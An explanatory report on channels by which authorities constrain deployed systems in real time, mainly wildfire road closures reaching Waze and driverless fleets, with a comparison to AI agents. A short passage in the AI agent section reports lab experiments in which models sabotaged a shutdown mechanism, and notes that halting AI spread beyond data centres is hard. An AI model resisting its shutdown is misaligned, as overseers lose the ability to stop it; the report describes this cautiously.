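# Channels for Public Authorities to Constrain Deployed AI Systems in Real Time

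## What a real-time constraint channel is

A constraint channel is the path by which a public authority's instruction changes what a deployed automated system does, from the official's decision to the confirmed effect. The system may be a navigation app, a fleet of driverless taxis or an AI program that acts through online accounts. A private company usually runs the system, so the authority has to work through that company. A channel operates in real time if the effect can be confirmed while the danger lasts, which in a wildfire means within minutes.

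In a hypothetical case, a brush fire crosses a ridge and the fire chief closes the canyon road below it. The highway is already jammed, so navigation apps on several thousand phones now rate the canyon road as the quickest way out of town, and driverless taxis are heading for it too. The chief can block one end of the road with a fire engine, but her order doesn't affect the phones or taxis until it reaches the computers that choose their routes. Drivers in Los Angeles faced a real version of this problem during the 2017 Skirball fire.

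### The steps between a decision and an empty road

Every channel needs the steps below, whatever kind of machine it constrains. The list includes noticing the danger, which comes before the channel itself, because any delay in noticing delays the order.

1. Someone notices the danger. A fire can cross a road well before any agency has recorded a closure, which raises the question of how much of the delay has already passed by the time a message exists.
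2. An official decides to act. The question here is one of legal power: which law lets this person restrict this company's machines, and how far the restriction may go.
3. Someone writes the instruction in a form that the company's computers can use. "The canyon road is closed" leaves open between which junctions, in which direction and until when. How a remark on a fire radio becomes a closed segment on a digital map is a question of data formats and of who does the typing.
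4. The sender proves who sent it. The company needs authentication, a check that the message comes from its stated sender and that nobody has altered it. It also needs authorization, a check that this sender may give this order. How a night-shift employee can make both checks in a minute or two is a harder problem than it sounds.
5. The message reaches the company. It may go by telephone or through a data connection, but either route works only if the agency and the company have set it up beforehand, and so the question becomes why either of them would take the trouble.
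6. The machines obey. At some enforcement point, meaning a place where an order can be made to take effect, the company changes a map, a fleet instruction or a permission. A road map offers an obvious place to do this. For AI agents there are several candidates, and which of them would work is an open question.
7. Someone confirms the effect. A receipt for the message is poor evidence that the taxis have left the canyon. If one of them stayed and someone was hurt, the record of who knew what, and when, will matter to the question of liability.
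8. Someone lifts the constraint. A closure that nobody cancels goes on diverting traffic after the fire is out, and somebody bears the cost of an order that was mistaken or lasted too long.

Latency is the time from an event, or from an order, to the change in the system's behaviour, and the two measurements can differ greatly. Suppose the fire reaches the road twenty minutes before the chief sends a message, and the taxi company redirects its cars ninety seconds after the message arrives. The latency is ninety seconds from the order but more than twenty-one minutes from the event, and faster software at the taxi company would barely reduce the second figure.

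### Advice and orders, limits and stops

An authority can inform a company or command it. An advisory feed informs: it is data that an authority publishes and a company may use or ignore. Most road closures reach navigation apps this way. Waze fetches each agency's file "every few minutes", according to *Feed Setup*, its instructions for agencies that want to supply closures. Engineers call this method polling. Waze also takes closures from its users and volunteer map editors, and its software infers others from the absence of traffic. A fire department that supplies a feed has no say in the rules Waze uses to settle conflicts between these sources. Under those rules, for example, if an editor deletes a closure that the software inferred and traffic still fails to appear, Waze will create the closure again.

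A binding order is an instruction that the law requires a company to carry out. California, for example, now requires driverless vehicle companies to direct their fleets out of an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency official's message. A binding order depends on a statute that authorizes it, a company within the state's jurisdiction, and a reliable way to tell a real official from an impostor. An advisory feed requires much less, because a company can ignore any entry it doubts.

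An instruction, whether advisory or binding, can be to limit a system or to stop it completely. A limit rules out some behaviour, such as entering a certain area or using a certain function, and leaves the rest running. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a summary of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, lists limits on a driverless fleet's size, location, speed and weather conditions. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, describes a similar range for AI, from slowing a system down, through disabling one of its capabilities, to suspending it or shutting it down. The bill also mentions moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

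A full stop is the easiest instruction to write, but it can be very dangerous if the system has no safe state, meaning a condition in which it can be left stopped without causing further harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running technology, describes a fire in July 2013 on the lead locomotive of an oil train parked near Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters shut off the locomotive's fuel and, following the railway's instructions, switched off its electrical breakers. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the hand brakes could not hold the train alone. The train rolled downhill into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people. In the invented canyon, a taxi that stops where it is may block the only lane the fire engines can use, so the chief would want it to drive out first.

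Officials can also act on one machine or, through the operator, on all of them. California's statute, which Counsel Stack publishes as *California § 38751* (2024), provides for both. An officer beside a stranded car can reach a remote employee of the company, who must be able to immobilize the car, move it as the officer directs or let the officer move it. An emergency geofencing message goes to the company and directs its driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. The call about a single car requires someone to have found it, while the message also covers cars that no official has seen, including those still on their way to the area. But if officials name the wrong road, every car in the fleet will avoid that road.

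### Navigation apps, driverless fleets and AI agents

A navigation app is a consumer service, such as Waze or Google Maps, that computes driving routes. Waze tells public agencies that its programme for cities can put their alerts before "hundreds of millions" of drivers on the two apps. A closure changes the route on the screen, but the driver decides whether to follow it. Drivers who see flames ahead can turn round even if the app's route continues forward, and drivers can also take a short cut they know into a closed canyon that the app's route avoids.

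In a driverless fleet, one company directs vehicles that have no human driver aboard. The largest recent example in this report is Waymo, which operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). An instruction to the fleet changes how the vehicles move, with no driver to persuade. There is also no driver to notice smoke, so the fleet depends on its sensors and on reports from people outside it. Waymo owns its cars, so it need not worry about owners who fail to install an update, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* points out.

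An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, accounts or devices, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. Running one agent usually involves several companies. The provider makes or serves the AI model, and the deployer runs a product or agent built on it. In the chief's town, a pharmacy might deploy an agent that books couriers through a courier firm's website, using a model from a provider in another state that runs in a third company's data centre. Perez distinguishes the model, which only emits a request to book a courier, from the conventional program that holds the pharmacy's account and carries out the request. Revoking that program's password stops the bookings whatever the model produces. Possible enforcement points therefore include the model server, the account, the gateway through which the agent reaches its tools, and the data centre.

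| | Navigation app | Driverless fleet | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the instruction | The driver, if willing | The vehicle | The program around the model |
| Who can change the behaviour centrally | The app company | The fleet company | Provider, deployer or infrastructure operator, each in part |
| How an order can describe its target | Road segment and time | Area and time | Function, account, user or type of action |
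| What a full stop leaves behind | Drivers without directions | Stationary cars, perhaps with passengers | Half-finished tasks and instructions already sent |

The three are worth comparing because in each, a few central operators serve very many users and can quickly change the behaviour of all their systems without anyone visiting a machine. This is why a message to one company is worth sending. Ordinary cars with updatable software share this structure. Perez notes that when the federal safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, the remedy was an over-the-air update, and every car stayed on the road.

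The comparison is weakest on location. A road has coordinates, so the fire chief, the map company and the taxi can all identify the same stretch of it. Many of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, selling shares or deleting a file, have no location that an order could specify. The order must describe its target in some other way, and the company must be able to match that description to what its systems record. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two AI models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

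Agents can also act faster than cars. A car needs a minute or more to reach the fire, but an agent may have done something irreversible before an official has picked up the phone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on agents for reasons like this, particularly where many agents interact. An authority also cannot count on there being a central operator. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down a system is fairly straightforward while it stays inside data centres but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Unlike a routing server, an agent may also try to prevent its own shutdown. Perez cites laboratory experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, though he cautions that they show only that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

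### Why licences, recalls and court orders are too slow

Governments already have strong powers over companies that run automated systems, such as restricting a licence, overseeing a recall or going to court. These powers can change what a fleet does for months, but they take days to years to use, which is too slow to help the chief during the fire.

A licence action in November 2026 was about as fast as such actions get. Potter gives the dates in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The California DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11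 November, six days after the first incident. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. Six days is fast enough to correct a pattern of behaviour, but too slow to keep a particular car out of a particular closure.

Recalls are slower. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, and seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to the notice quoted by InsideEVs, Waymo's safety committee met the day after the May events, and the company paused freeway rides that month. Waymo could change the cars' behaviour long before the recall paperwork existed, which suggests that review and procedure cause most of the delay in a recall.

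Courts can take longer still. Perez describes a dispute over whether LinkedIn could block a company's automated data collection, which took more than five years to resolve. A judge can grant a temporary order much sooner, but only after a claimant has recognized the harm and brought it to court. Even aviation regulators, who can ground aircraft without asking a judge, usually act after an accident. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect on 13 March 2019, within days of the model's second fatal crash and two days after China had grounded it.

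Powers that take time to use can still help in a fast-moving emergency. Under California's rules, the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its vehicles violate an emergency zone, which gives the company a reason to have someone ready when the fire chief's message arrives.

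## How a road closure reaches a navigation app and changes a route

A closure feed is a machine-readable list of closed roads that an agency publishes for navigation apps. Suppose the fire chief's town has such a feed, and the canyon road has just closed. Someone in the town's offices must enter the closure on a screen so that it is added to the feed file. Waze must then add the closure from the file to its map and use the updated map to calculate each phone's route. Google Maps can show the same closure because Waze shares agencies' closures with it.

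### Building and publishing the file

The town first has to join Waze for Cities, the company's free programme for public authorities. Transport departments, emergency services and road operators can apply. Waze reviews each application before it opens an account on the Partner Hub, the website where agencies submit their data. A town that waits until a fire to apply will probably get its account too late.

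The town's software then writes the closure in Waze's own format, the Closure and Incident Feed Specification (CIFS). A CIFS file can be in XML or JSON, two common ways of laying out data as labelled text. An invented entry for the canyon road might look like this in JSON:

```json
{
  "incidents": [
    {
      "id": "canyon-0417",
      "type": "ROAD_CLOSED",
      "subtype": "ROAD_CLOSED_HAZARD",
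      "street": "Canyon Rd",
      "polyline": "34.101200 -118.502300 34.104800 -118.503900 34.109100 -118.501700",
      "direction": "BOTH_DIRECTIONS",
      "starttime": "2026-10-14T17:20:00-07:00",
      "endtime": "2026-10-14T23:00:00-07:00",
      "description": "Brush fire: road closed"
    }
  ]
}
```

Waze's *CIFS specification* requires each closure report to include an identifier, type, street, polyline and start time. The identifier must stay the same for as long as the closure lasts. The polyline traces the road as a series of latitude and longitude pairs, and their order gives the direction of the traffic affected. The description should stay under 40 characters. The format has no field for the official who closed the road or for how dangerous the road is, so only the subtype and description distinguish a closure for a canyon fire from one for a street fair.

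The town puts the file at a web address, which it can protect with a password, and submits that address through the Partner Hub. According to Waze's *Constructing a partner feed*, staff check the file's structure, fix small faults themselves and return the file if the faults are serious. After this setup check, Waze polls the file every few minutes, and a new closure may take several more minutes to appear in the app.

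Waze treats the latest file as the current list of closures, so the town can reopen the canyon on the map by deleting its entry. Waze then removes the closure even if its end time is days away, according to a reply on Waze's *Partner Feed Specs* forum page.

### Matching the file to the map

Waze divides the roads on its map into segments, and its software has to work out which segments the town's polyline describes. Winding roads make this harder. Waze's *Road closure information* warns that processing often fails when a closure is given only as two end points, and it asks for several points along each segment. It recommends end points at least 30 metres apart and a line no longer than 20 kilometres.

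The software also compares street names. It can match "I-95S" and "JFK Memorial Highway" to the same road, but a closure that runs across two street names will probably fail, even if the line is exact. If the canyon road changes its name at the town boundary, the town needs two entries. The software can only close whole segments, so a fire that has crossed one bend will close the road along the entire segment, which may cut off houses that drivers could still reach safely.

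When an entry is incomplete or incompatible, Waze sends it to volunteer map editors as a "map problem", and they approve or reject it by hand. A misspelt street name could therefore delay an otherwise automatic closure while the fire spreads. The town can find such faults beforehand by publishing a test closure for each likely evacuation road, or at least by checking the road names in Waze's map editor.

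The end time is optional, and an agency may leave it out when nobody knows how long a fire will last. According to Waze's current documentation, a closure without an end time expires after 14 days unless the agency extends it. The agency can change the end time later, but Waze advises against software that keeps recalculating it from the current time. Someone in the town therefore has to remember to extend or delete the closure.

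### Other ways to enter a closure

A town without a feed can enter the closure by hand in the Waze Map Editor, a website that shows the map's segments. An employee with a partner account selects the canyon road, enters the times and saves. Waze says that closures from the editor or a feed appear one to four minutes after entry, a shorter delay than the one in its feed instructions. Agencies can also email a spreadsheet or a marked map, but staff may take up to two business days to process it.

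Volunteer editors use the same tool. For a crisis, such as a hurricane or a large evacuation, Waze's *Create and Manage Crisis Events & Road Closures* usually limits adding closures to editors at level 4 or above. Waze's crisis team reviews the crisis event before publishing it. An official who has a list of closed streets but nobody to draw them on the map can email the list to that team.

Drivers can report a closure from the road. According to Waze's *Report road closures*, a report immediately changes the route of the driver who made it, but other drivers see the closure only after more people have reported it. If a driver's report conflicts with a closure from another source, the software removes the driver's report. Official feeds do not have this priority over volunteer editors. In Waze's example, an agency's feed closes a road from 8:30 to 10:30 and an editor closes it from 9:00 to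 10:00. The editor's closure applies from 9:00 to 10:00 and the agency's applies before and after, so the road stays closed throughout.

Many local governments already record road closures in ArcGIS, Esri's mapping software. Esri's *ArcGIS Users Can Provide Road Closure Data to Additional Consumer Apps* (July 2026) announced that governments could register their existing closure layer with Waze for Cities, so that Waze and Google Maps would use it. Apple Maps and TomTom were already taking closures from the same Esri product, so a clerk can now draw the canyon closure once for all four services.

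The conversion loses some detail. Esri's form has a field for lane impact, and Waze turns "All Lanes" into a closure but "Some Lanes" into a hazard warning. If a clerk picks the wrong item, Waze can still route drivers through the canyon. The form also has a field that records whether some traffic may still enter. Waze ignores it because its closures apply to all drivers, so a road closed except to residents appears as closed to everyone.

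The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is an American format for roadworks data, and its successor is the Connected Work Zones standard. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Connected Corridors*, 35 states publish roadworks data in one or the other. Waze accepts WZDx if the agency fills in the field for the effect on vehicles, which separates a full closure from a lane closure, according to Waze's *Overview*. WZDx describes roadworks, so a closure caused by a fire needs another format. In February 2023, ITS JPO, the US transport department's office for intelligent transport systems, released a related format called TDx that covers crashes, natural disasters and weather. The Federal Highway Administration still describes shared formats for incidents and weather as under development.

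European road authorities use DATEX II, a data format that can describe far more than closures. Its profile for closures distinguishes a closed road, a closed carriageway and a rolling roadblock, in which vehicles deliberately hold traffic back. The profile lets each agency choose how to describe the location, so two agencies can both follow it and still send files that need different software to read. Waze supports only part of the format.

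European law goes further than the American arrangements by obliging traffic information services to include the traffic restrictions and temporary traffic measures that authorities publish through a national access point (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.2.2022 supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU*, 2022). A closure that diverts traffic round a fire seems to fit the regulation's definition of a temporary measure. However, the regulation sets no deadline in minutes, and it doesn't require authorities to digitize anything, so it doesn't help an authority that announces its closures only by radio.

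### The reports that come back

Data also flows from drivers to the agencies. Waze gives each partner a feed of drivers' reports of crashes, hazards and stopped vehicles in its area, refreshed every two minutes. The feed also includes traffic jams, which the company detects by comparing current speeds with past ones. An agency can show the feed on its control room map and may learn that a road is blocked before anyone calls to report it.

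Each report has two scores. The reliability score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on the reporter's record and on other drivers' reactions. The confidence score depends only on reactions. Its formula adds ten for each comment or thumbs-up, subtracts ten for each "Not there", divides the total by 20 and caps the result at 5. If a report has no comments or thumbs-up, two drivers who tap "Not there" bring its score to −1, and Waze then removes it automatically. This is reasonable for potholes, but when a fire comes and goes across a road, two drivers who pass during a lull could remove a correct warning. The feed also holds at most 5,000 events, which could be too few for a large region in a disaster.

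An agency can check the return feed for its closure, which should appear there once published, but the feed doesn't show whether every phone has changed its route. When a closure seems to have failed, Waze tells agencies to compare at least two phones, and to delete the destination from the app's history if the driver has already used the closed road.

### Closures and warnings

When an entry in the town's file has the type `ROAD_CLOSED`, the app stops routing drivers along the segments it lists. Every other type, including `ACCIDENT` and `HAZARD`, puts a symbol on the map and a pop-up on nearby phones but has no direct effect on routes, according to Waze's specification. If the town reports the fire as a hazard, the app can warn drivers about the canyon and still route them into it.

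Waze's *Inform drivers of large-scale unplanned disruptions* lets an agency outline an affected area and describe what has happened, but the agency still has to add each road closure separately. The disruption must be likely to affect at least 100,000 drivers and last more than three hours, so a small town's canyon fire might not qualify.

An evacuation zone affects routes more than a warning does but less than a closure. If an agency has sent Waze the zone's boundaries in advance, it can activate the zone by email, and the app's default route will then go around it even if the journey takes longer. Drivers can still choose a faster route through the zone unless the roads inside are marked as closed. If officials draw the zone during the emergency, Waze warns drivers whose destination is inside it but says the app may route others through it until the map is updated. The company describes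 the use of advance boundaries as a pilot in a few places on the US east coast. Elsewhere, an authority that wants to keep through traffic out of a danger area has to close the roads in it one by one.

### How a closure changes the calculation

A navigation app treats the road network as a graph, a set of junctions joined by links. Each link has a weight, usually the expected travel time, and the app looks for the route with the lowest total. Waze and Google keep their exact methods private. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), a report by a Los Angeles radio station, lists speed, distance, traffic and a preference for main roads among the factors in choosing a route. Travel time alone is enough to show how a closure affects a route.

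In this example, the chief's area has four junctions. A is the town centre, B is the mouth of the canyon, C is the highway ramp and D is a safe junction beyond the hills. The drive from A to B takes three minutes, and the drive from A to C takes four. A one-way link road runs from B to C and takes two minutes to drive. The canyon road runs from B to D, and the highway runs from C to D.

On an ordinary evening, the canyon road takes 14 minutes and the highway takes 10. The full highway route takes 4 + 10 = 14 minutes and the full canyon route takes 3 + 14 = 17, so the app recommends the highway. After the fire starts, evacuees fill the highway, and its time rises to 30 minutes. The canyon's residents have already left, so the canyon road has less traffic and takes only 9 minutes. The canyon route now takes 3 + 9 = 12 minutes and the highway route takes 4 + 30 = 34.

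| Route from A to D | Ordinary evening | Fire, no report | Fire, hazard report only | Fire, canyon road closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canyon (A–B–D) | 17 min | 12 min | 12 min, with a warning | Unavailable |
| Highway (A–C–D) | 14 min | 34 min | 34 min | 34 min |
| Link road and highway (A–B–C–D) | 15 min | 35 min | 35 min | 35 min |
| Recommended route | Highway | Canyon | Canyon | Highway |

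A computer can find these answers without listing every route, which would be impossible in a real city. One standard method, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outward from the start and always continues from the nearest junction it hasn't yet processed. During the fire, it starts at A and records three minutes for B and four for C. It continues from B first because B is nearer. Through B, the canyon road reaches D in a total of 12 minutes, and the link road reaches C in five, which is slower than the four already recorded. The method then continues from C, but the highway reaches D in a total of 34 minutes, so the canyon route remains the fastest.

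The hazard report changes none of these numbers. The closure deletes the link from B to D, and when the method runs again, the fastest route to D is the highway, at 34 minutes. A driver who has already reached B gets a new route along the link road and the highway, which takes 32 minutes. Adding a time penalty to the canyon instead of closing it might not divert drivers. With a 20-minute penalty for the fire, the canyon route would take 32 minutes, still two minutes less than the highway.

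The example also shows why an evacuation can lead an app to send drivers down a dangerous road. Congestion slows the safe road while the dangerous one empties, and both changes make the dangerous road more likely to be the faster route. During the Skirball fire in December 2017, Los Angeles police said that apps had directed drivers into burning neighbourhoods under evacuation orders. The radio station KPCC suggested that the apps may have chosen these roads because they were empty and nobody had sent the apps the boundaries of the evacuation zone. Neither Waze nor Google had responded to the station's questions. The explanation fits the way routing works but is unconfirmed for that fire.

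Waze's software can also infer from missing traffic that some roads are closed. A sudden absence of cars on a busy road is good evidence that something has blocked it. The evidence is much weaker on a canyon road that carries few cars at night, and a handful of drivers sent there by the app could be enough to make the road look open.

### When Waze reopens a road

Waze's software suspends a correctly published closure, even if the town hasn't lifted it, when it detects enough vehicles on the closed segment. The app can then route drivers along that road again. The closure resumes when the traffic stops. Waze gives the example of a closure scheduled from 7 to 10 p.m. Cars are still using the road at 7, so the closure doesn't take effect until 7:15, when the road is empty. The software suspends the closure when traffic reappears at 8:30 and reactivates it five minutes later, after no further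 traffic.

This makes sense because road crews finish early, officials forget to delete entries, and a closure without an end time could otherwise divert traffic for two weeks. According to the editors' guide on Wazeopedia, a closure placed on an open road by mistake affects drivers for only a few minutes before through traffic deactivates it.

Experience in Alaska suggests that the correction is less dependable on remote roads. In *Restricting Unauthorized Closures of Major Highways in Alaska*, a thread on Waze's forum, a participant from a partner agency describes a summer of wildfires in which other people's map edits wrongly closed major highways. One edit closed 17 miles of highway and led Waze to suggest a detour of more than 360 miles. The agency removed it by hand. The participant asked whether Waze could reserve such closures for government accounts, and another forum member replied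 that it could not. The thread mentions patchy mobile coverage, which may explain why traffic didn't correct the error, since the software can only count vehicles whose positions it receives.

In a fire, however, cars on a closed road are poor evidence that the road is safe. They may belong to residents who are still escaping or to drivers who missed the warning. If the town closes the canyon in both directions while residents are driving out, their cars could keep the closure from taking effect, as in the 7 p.m. example. A suspension could also sustain itself, because once the canyon is back in the calculation at nine minutes, the app will send more drivers there, and their phones will supply the traffic that keeps the closure suspended. Waze's *Mastering the "Turn Off Traffic Detection" in the WME* offers some reassurance that the mechanism needs a relatively large amount of traffic before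 it acts, but it gives no number.

A police car parked across the canyon's entrance would largely solve the problem by stopping most vehicles. The risk is greatest on roads that officials have closed on the map but have nobody to guard. Early in a fast fire, most closed roads may be unguarded, and these are the roads where the town depends most on the app.

Agencies can prevent suspension with an option in the map editor, now called "Turn Off Traffic Detection", that keeps a closure active whatever traffic appears. Waze lists "mandatory closures ordered by authorities" among the option's proper uses. Under the company's narrower instructions for crises, editors should use it only beside a carpool lane or service road, where the software might confuse traffic on two parallel roads. An editor who follows those instructions would not use it for a canyon fire. The CIFS specification lists no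 field for the option, so a town that relies on its automatic feed would also have to open the map editor to use it.

There is little firm evidence on how often suspension goes wrong in emergencies. Waze's *Building Resilient Communities* gives figures for the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, when the company worked with seven local volunteer editors, California's emergency office and an evacuation-mapping firm. Closures covered about 5,000 road segments and affected 177,500 drives, so the system can evidently handle closures on the scale of a major disaster. But the company's account doesn't count suspended closures or drivers who entered closed roads, so it can't show whether the closures worked when officials needed them.

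For an unguarded road in a fire, the town's best course is probably to enter the closure by hand, switch off traffic detection and set an end time that someone will review. If that person forgets, the canyon road stays closed on the map until the end time, even if cars are using it again. This usually does less harm than sending cars into a fire, but wrongly closing the only way out can be deadly.

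The European regulation suggests a less drastic remedy. It requires services that use official traffic data to help ensure that the authority learns of any inaccuracy without delay. Waze marks suspended closures in its map editor, where an official can find them by checking. An automatic alert that cars were entering the closed canyon would let the chief send an officer to the junction, or confirm that the road had reopened, before the app changed anyone's route.

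## Where the delay arises when a fire outruns the map

Waze takes only a few minutes to show drivers a correctly drawn closure, but the fire may already have been moving towards the road for an hour while people made phone calls, argued and looked for the right map.

### Adding up the delay

The latency from the event is the sum of seven times:

L = detect + decide + enter + poll + check + deliver + act

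Detection ends when news of the fire reaches someone who can order a closure, which may be long after the first person sees flames. Decision ends when that official gives the order, and entry ends when a clerk has put the closure in the feed file. The other four terms cover the remaining time until the driver turns, starting with the wait for Waze's next poll.

Only the polling time can be calculated with simple arithmetic. If Waze fetches the file every P minutes, a newly published closure waits at most P minutes for the next fetch. The fire's timing is unrelated to the fetch schedule, so every wait between zero and P is equally likely, and the average is P/2.

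In the fire chief's town, suppose the clock starts when the fire crosses the ridge above the canyon, the fire advances 100 metres a minute, and Waze polls every four minutes. The other times in the table are also assumptions.

| Step | Assumed time | Fire's advance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: a resident calls and a crew confirms | 5 min | 500 m |
| Decide: the chief orders the closure | 10 min | 1,000 m |
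| Enter: a clerk draws the closure | 5 min | 500 m |
| Poll: average wait | 2 min | 200 m |
| Check: Waze matches the closure to its map | 3 min | 300 m |
| Deliver: the phone gets the change | 1 min | 100 m |
| Act: the driver turns | 1 min | 100 m |
| Total | 27 min | 2,700 m |

If the canyon road is less than 2.7 kilometres from the ridge, the fire reaches it before the drivers turn away. With the longest polling wait, the total delay is 29 minutes, in which the fire travels 2.9 kilometres. Notifying Waze instantly instead of waiting for a poll would save two minutes on average, and halving the chief's decision time would save five.

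Embers can shorten the available time further. The *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), by Los Angeles County's consultant Citygate Associates, maps embers that probably landed up to a mile ahead of the fire. The fire in the example would take 16 minutes to cover that mile.

In the example, people take 20 of the 27 minutes before the feed has anything in it, but that figure is an assumption in the table. Checking whether it is fair requires records from real fires.

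### The Skirball fire, December 2017

On the morning of 6 December 2017, the Skirball fire closed Interstate 405 in the hills on the west side of Los Angeles. Commuters looked for another route while the side streets of Bel Air, a hillside district beside the freeway, emptied as residents fled.

USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) contains the best-documented example of this routing. A reporter driving to the Getty Center museum that morning asked Waze for an alternative to the freeway, and the app suggested Bellagio Road, which runs into the middle of Bel Air. A police officer was already at the intersection turning cars back because the road led to the fire, but the app didn't show the closure.

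Other accounts are weaker evidence. Police said apps had sent drivers into burning neighbourhoods, but the news reports give no times or routes. USA Today also quoted drivers' posts on Twitter. One driver complained that Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps all still offered the closed freeway, and another that Waze had suggested a route through a wildfire to save eight minutes. These posts may well be accurate, but nobody appears to have checked them. A third driver tried to report the freeway closure, but Waze wouldn't accept a report from someone outside the area. That rule helps prevent pranks and mistakes, but in this case it also blocked a correct report.

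The police advice softened within a day. The Los Angeles Times had reported that the police department was telling drivers to avoid navigation apps. When CNET followed up on Thursday for *California wildfires* (2017), the department first said it was still working out what to advise. Officer Mike Lopez then said drivers could use the apps but should be careful near the fires. A sergeant added that officers were standing at key junctions to stop people from driving into the area by mistake.

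Google told CNET that it used algorithms and manual work to account for closures, and that it would keep updating its map. Waze described itself as the only resource with real-time routing and up-to-date evacuation routes. By then its map showed about 110 closed road segments in the fire areas and 16 shelters. A Waze spokesperson told USA Today that the police warning was based on information from Wednesday morning, and that staff had worked hard that afternoon to correct the map. She said that on a normal day the app would have shown such neighbourhoods as off limits within an hour or two.

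An hour or two is much longer than any plausible polling interval. The spokesperson didn't break the delay down by step, but verification was one likely cause. The city's transport department told KPCC that a closure went through several checks, starting with officers in the field, before anyone reported it to Waze. Volunteer editors may have accounted for some of the remaining delay.

Part of the problem lay inside the companies. On Thursday, a web search for the fires brought up Google's crisis map, which used California's public data to show where they had spread. But USA Today found that Google Maps gave directions through the region with no mention of fire. A fire's outline doesn't show which roads the police have closed, but it would have been enough for a warning.

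On Friday 8 December, city councillor Paul Koretz introduced a motion for the fire and transport departments to report on their efforts to work with the apps' developers to keep drivers out of evacuated areas. He told City News Service that the diverted traffic had endangered drivers and clogged streets that residents and fire engines needed, according to the OC Register. Koretz thought a simple code change would prevent a repeat. That seems optimistic, since nobody had sent the apps the boundaries of the evacuation zone.

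### The Palisades fire, January 2025

Official reviews of the January 2025 fires give times for many of the steps that the Skirball reports leave vague. The Palisades fire began on the morning of 7 January in the hills above Pacific Palisades, a coastal district of Los Angeles. Detection was quick. In LAFD's *Palisades Fire After-Action Review Report* (2025), the city fire department puts the first emergency call at about 10:29 a.m., and a remote camera recorded smoke a minute later. (LAPD's *2025 Palisades Fire After-Action Report* (2025), the police review, has a first radio call at 10:23.)

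At 10:46 the officer coordinating the helicopters gave an early forecast that the fire could exceed 200 acres and threaten buildings within 20 minutes. He had tried several times to reach the incident commander, the officer in charge of the response, on the command radio channel, and finally gave the forecast to the dispatch centre on another channel.

At 11:12 the city sent an alert telling residents to get ready for a possible evacuation. At 11:20 a chief officer told dispatchers that nobody was evacuating yet. At 11:25 the incident commander asked them to issue an evacuation for the whole Palisades area. When they asked whether he meant an order or a warning, he told them to stand by. Houses were already beginning to burn. If dispatchers had used a form that required them to select "order" or "warning", the commander would still have had to decide which one he meant.

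At 11:32 a.m., the officer taking over command asked for an evacuation order extending to the coast highway. The city issued its first orders at 12:07 p.m., 98 minutes after the first call and 35 minutes after that request. The difficulties LAFD listed may explain part of the delay. For an extended period, the first commander couldn't find a police representative who knew how to run a large evacuation. The newest evacuation maps left out the choke points that older maps showed, so staff went back to the old ones.

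The request to close Palisades Drive, the road up to the Palisades Highlands neighbourhood, came late too. The incident commander made the closure the police's priority at 11:52, 83 minutes after the first call. That was also 27 minutes after the first request for an evacuation, even though closing a road ought to be an easier decision than displacing thousands of people.

By then many residents had left without waiting for an order. Their cars met incoming fire engines at Sunset Boulevard and Palisades Drive, where the fire department had put its staging area on the evacuation route. The LAPD reports a queue almost a mile long on a nearby street at 11:30. Some patrol cars took nearly 40 minutes to get through the traffic to the Palisades. Officers eventually told drivers to leave their cars and walk, at 1:05 p.m. according to the police but before noon according to the fire department. A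 bulldozer later pushed the abandoned cars aside.

Showing closures sooner on the navigation apps would have done little for the people in that queue, who knew which way they wanted to go but couldn't move. It might have helped more with people driving in. The first police officer at the fire spent his time turning back residents who wanted to rescue relatives, pets and belongings.

Delivery to the phone, which takes one minute in the worked example, also failed in places. Power cuts quickly weakened mobile coverage, and it was useless for some hours, according to LAFD. The police received more than 160 calls for help with evacuation, many of them about people who had already got out but couldn't be reached by phone. A driver without a connection may never receive notice of a closure, even if an official enters it promptly.

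Waze's own account of the Los Angeles fires describes what it showed drivers but not when, so readers can't tell whether the closure of Palisades Drive appeared in five minutes or two hours. Besides closing road segments, the company added 195 evacuation zones, which 17,100 drivers viewed, and sent shelter locations to 2.5 million. LAPD puts the number of people evacuated in the Palisades fire alone at more than 60,000. Drivers and evacuees are different groups, so these figures can't be converted to a percentage, but they suggest that many evacuees never looked at a zone in the app.

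### The Eaton fire, the same night

The Eaton fire started at about 6:15 that evening in the mountains above Altadena, an unincorporated community north-east of Los Angeles. The county sent its first advisory at 6:48 and its first evacuation orders at 7:26, for areas that included eastern Altadena. The area west of Lake Avenue, a north–south street, got no order until 3:25 a.m.

Unlike in the Palisades, the commanders couldn't see the fire. High winds grounded every aircraft at 6:45 p.m., and smoke and darkness hid the slopes. Satellite maps from FireGuard, a National Guard programme, later showed the fire spreading west across the mountains between 9:08 and 9:52 p.m. Nobody at the command post had these maps that night, according to Citygate Associates.

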